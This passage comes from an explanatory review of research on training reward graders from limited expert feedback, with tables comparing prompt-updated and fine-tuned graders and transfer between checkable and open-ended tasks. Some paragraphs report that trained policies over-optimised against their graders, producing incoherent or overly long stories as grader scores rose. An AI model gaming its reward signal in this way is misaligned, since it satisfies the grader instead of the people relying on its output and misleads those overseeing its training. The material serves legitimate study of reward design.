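3. Have the expert assess new work from the current policy.
4. Update the grader with this feedback and continue training.

They tried two ways of updating the grader. One changed only its prompt, usually by adding a rubric that a strong model wrote after comparing ten of the expert's assessments with the grader's. The other fine-tuned the grader to reproduce the expert's full assessments, including the critiques. The table also shows how many times more expert samples direct training used than each method.

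| Grader | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Given the expert's instructions but no feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Updated through its prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on fewer samples | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on the most samples | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

The rubric was no better than the grader's original instructions for research plans. It helped for stories, but nearly all the improvement came after the first update. Putting the expert's assessments in the prompt as worked examples mostly failed, except for a version with separate examples for each story topic, which recovered about 35%.

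Ye and Benton also tried choosing the most informative work for the expert to assess, such as stories where the grader's own scores varied most or its judgement differed from the expert's. The resulting prompts were no better than prompts based on random stories. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, however, found that targeted labels helped far more than random ones. The results don't necessarily conflict, because a prompt can hold only a handful of assessments, while Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues trained on thousands of labels.

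Written feedback mattered most in the fine-tuning experiments. When a story grader learned only the expert's scores, the model trained against it over-optimised within 200 steps in every round, even though the grader had as many samples as in the largest fine-tuning run. When the grader learned the full assessments, Ye and Benton could train for 800 steps between updates. A grader given the critiques without the scores did as well as one given both.

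The comparison doesn't fully isolate the value of written feedback. The grader that learned full assessments also wrote a critique before it scored a story, while the one that learned only scores gave a number straight away. Some of the difference may come from this extra reasoning. Ye and Benton also didn't test preference pairs, which contain even less information than a score out of 100. An earlier project, *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language*, also fine-tuned a model on written feedback instead of rankings, using about 1,000 records.

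### When agreement with the expert isn't enough

Ye and Benton wanted to predict whether a grader would improve the policy, so they measured whether the grader and the expert preferred the same answers to the same prompt. For each prompt, they calculated the correlation between the expert's advantages and the grader's, where an answer's advantage is its score minus the average score for that prompt. They then averaged these correlations over prompts.

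Suppose the health assistant writes four answers about a child's fever. The physician scores them 70, 60, 50 and 40, and the grader scores them 80, 60, 70 and 50.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician's advantage | +15 | +5 | −5 | −15 |
| Grader's advantage | +15 | −5 | +5 | −15 |

The correlation is 0.8. Training makes an answer more likely if the grader gives it a positive advantage and less likely if the advantage is negative. For a small training step, the physician's average score therefore changes roughly in proportion to the average product of the grader's advantage and the physician's. Here that average is 100, so her score should rise.

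In practice, the expert's scores sometimes fell after a positive correlation. The correlation dropped during training, so a value measured at the start soon went out of date. But the scores sometimes fell even while the correlation on current stories was still positive. Ye and Benton suggest that stories improve gradually but can suddenly become incoherent or far too long, and a few such failures can outweigh many small gains. The calculation based on small steps almost always predicted an improvement, even when the expert's scores were falling.

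The measure was still useful for choosing between graders made in the same way, such as two versions of a rubric. But estimating it well took about 1,000 expert samples, and together with the checks for over-optimisation, this used most of the expert samples in the experiments with prompts.

### What "few labels" means during training

The savings are large only in comparison with direct training. For stories, about 3,000 samples were 50 times fewer than direct training used, which implies about 150,000 for direct training. A twentyfold reduction would still leave about 7,500. At five minutes each, the physician would need almost four months of full-time work to assess that many answers. At 15 minutes each, including time to write a critique, she would need nearly a year.

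Starting with far fewer samples may make a grader worse. When Ye and Benton fine-tuned the story grader on a small number of assessments, it agreed with the expert less than before, and it improved only with more samples and repeated passes through them. They recommend a large first batch, and even their smallest fine-tuning runs began with 3,000 samples and added 1,500 at each update.

The timing of the labels mattered as well as their number. In one experiment, Ye and Benton retrained the original story model with graders from different rounds. Training with the first-round grader, which was trained only on the original model's stories, didn't recover the full gain, but training with the second- and third-round graders did. All the graders agreed with the expert about equally well on stories close to the original model's, but after several hundred training steps the later graders agreed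 with her more. A test on the original model's stories wouldn't have revealed this difference. The later graders were also trained on more samples, which may account for some of their advantage.

These results favour dividing the physician's time between the start of training and later stages. In the experiments with prompts, the expert assessed 100 samples after every 50 training steps. At that rate, checks alone would use up the physician's 500 labels in 250 steps, leaving none for updating the grader. A developer with so few labels would have to check less often and train more cautiously. The physician should also judge answers from the current policy, because the labelling model may make different errors on them than it did on the first policy's answers.

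No human expert took part in these experiments. A language model usually judges more consistently than a person, although Opus 4.1's scores for the same story still had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. For the research plans, the expert and the grader were both Claude models, which may have made the expert's standard easier to learn. Ye and Benton studied only two tasks and ran each method once or twice, though they report that the differences between methods were larger than the differences between runs. Because the expert also judged the final results, the experiments measure how well the policies satisfied that expert but not whether ordinary readers would enjoy the stories.

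### Transfer between open-ended and checkable tasks

Some tasks need no expert during training because a program can check the answer. If training on them also improved open-ended answers, the developer could save the physician's time. In *Where and What to Reward*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared versions of Qwen3-4B, each trained on 5,000 prompts, using either an automatic check of the final answer or a score from the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 as the reward. The "mixed subjects" were questions with known answers, mostly in science and engineering.

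| Training prompts | Reward | Maths | Programming | Open-ended chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Maths | Answer check | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Mixed subjects | Answer check | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% |
| Mixed subjects | Reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Training on chat improved maths and programming about as much as training on maths did, but training on maths with an answer check improved chat less than half as much as training on chat did. For the health assistant, this suggests that exercises in calculating doses can't replace the physician's judgement of whole answers. A developer can use both kinds of training, but the order matters. When Yin and colleagues trained on chat first and then on checked maths problems, the chat score fell from 61.2%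 to 52.2%.

The chat results depend on a reward model that was already trained on millions of preference pairs, so they don't show what a reward model based on 500 expert labels would do. Yin and colleagues also used no KL penalty, and because language models rather than people judged the chat answers, they couldn't have seen whether people began to like the answers less as the scores rose.

The reward may also explain less of the transfer to maths than it seems to. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an older model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 10,000 open-ended prompts. Its maths score rose from 54.0% to 59.6% with rewards from Skywork-Reward-V2, and to 59.7% with random rewards. The 7-billion-parameter version didn't improve at maths with either. On a set of science questions, the smaller model rose from 75.6% to 84.2% with the reward model but fell slightly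 with random rewards, so the reward did matter there. If the health assistant improves on tasks that the physician never judged, a developer can repeat the training with random rewards before attributing the improvement to the physician's labels.
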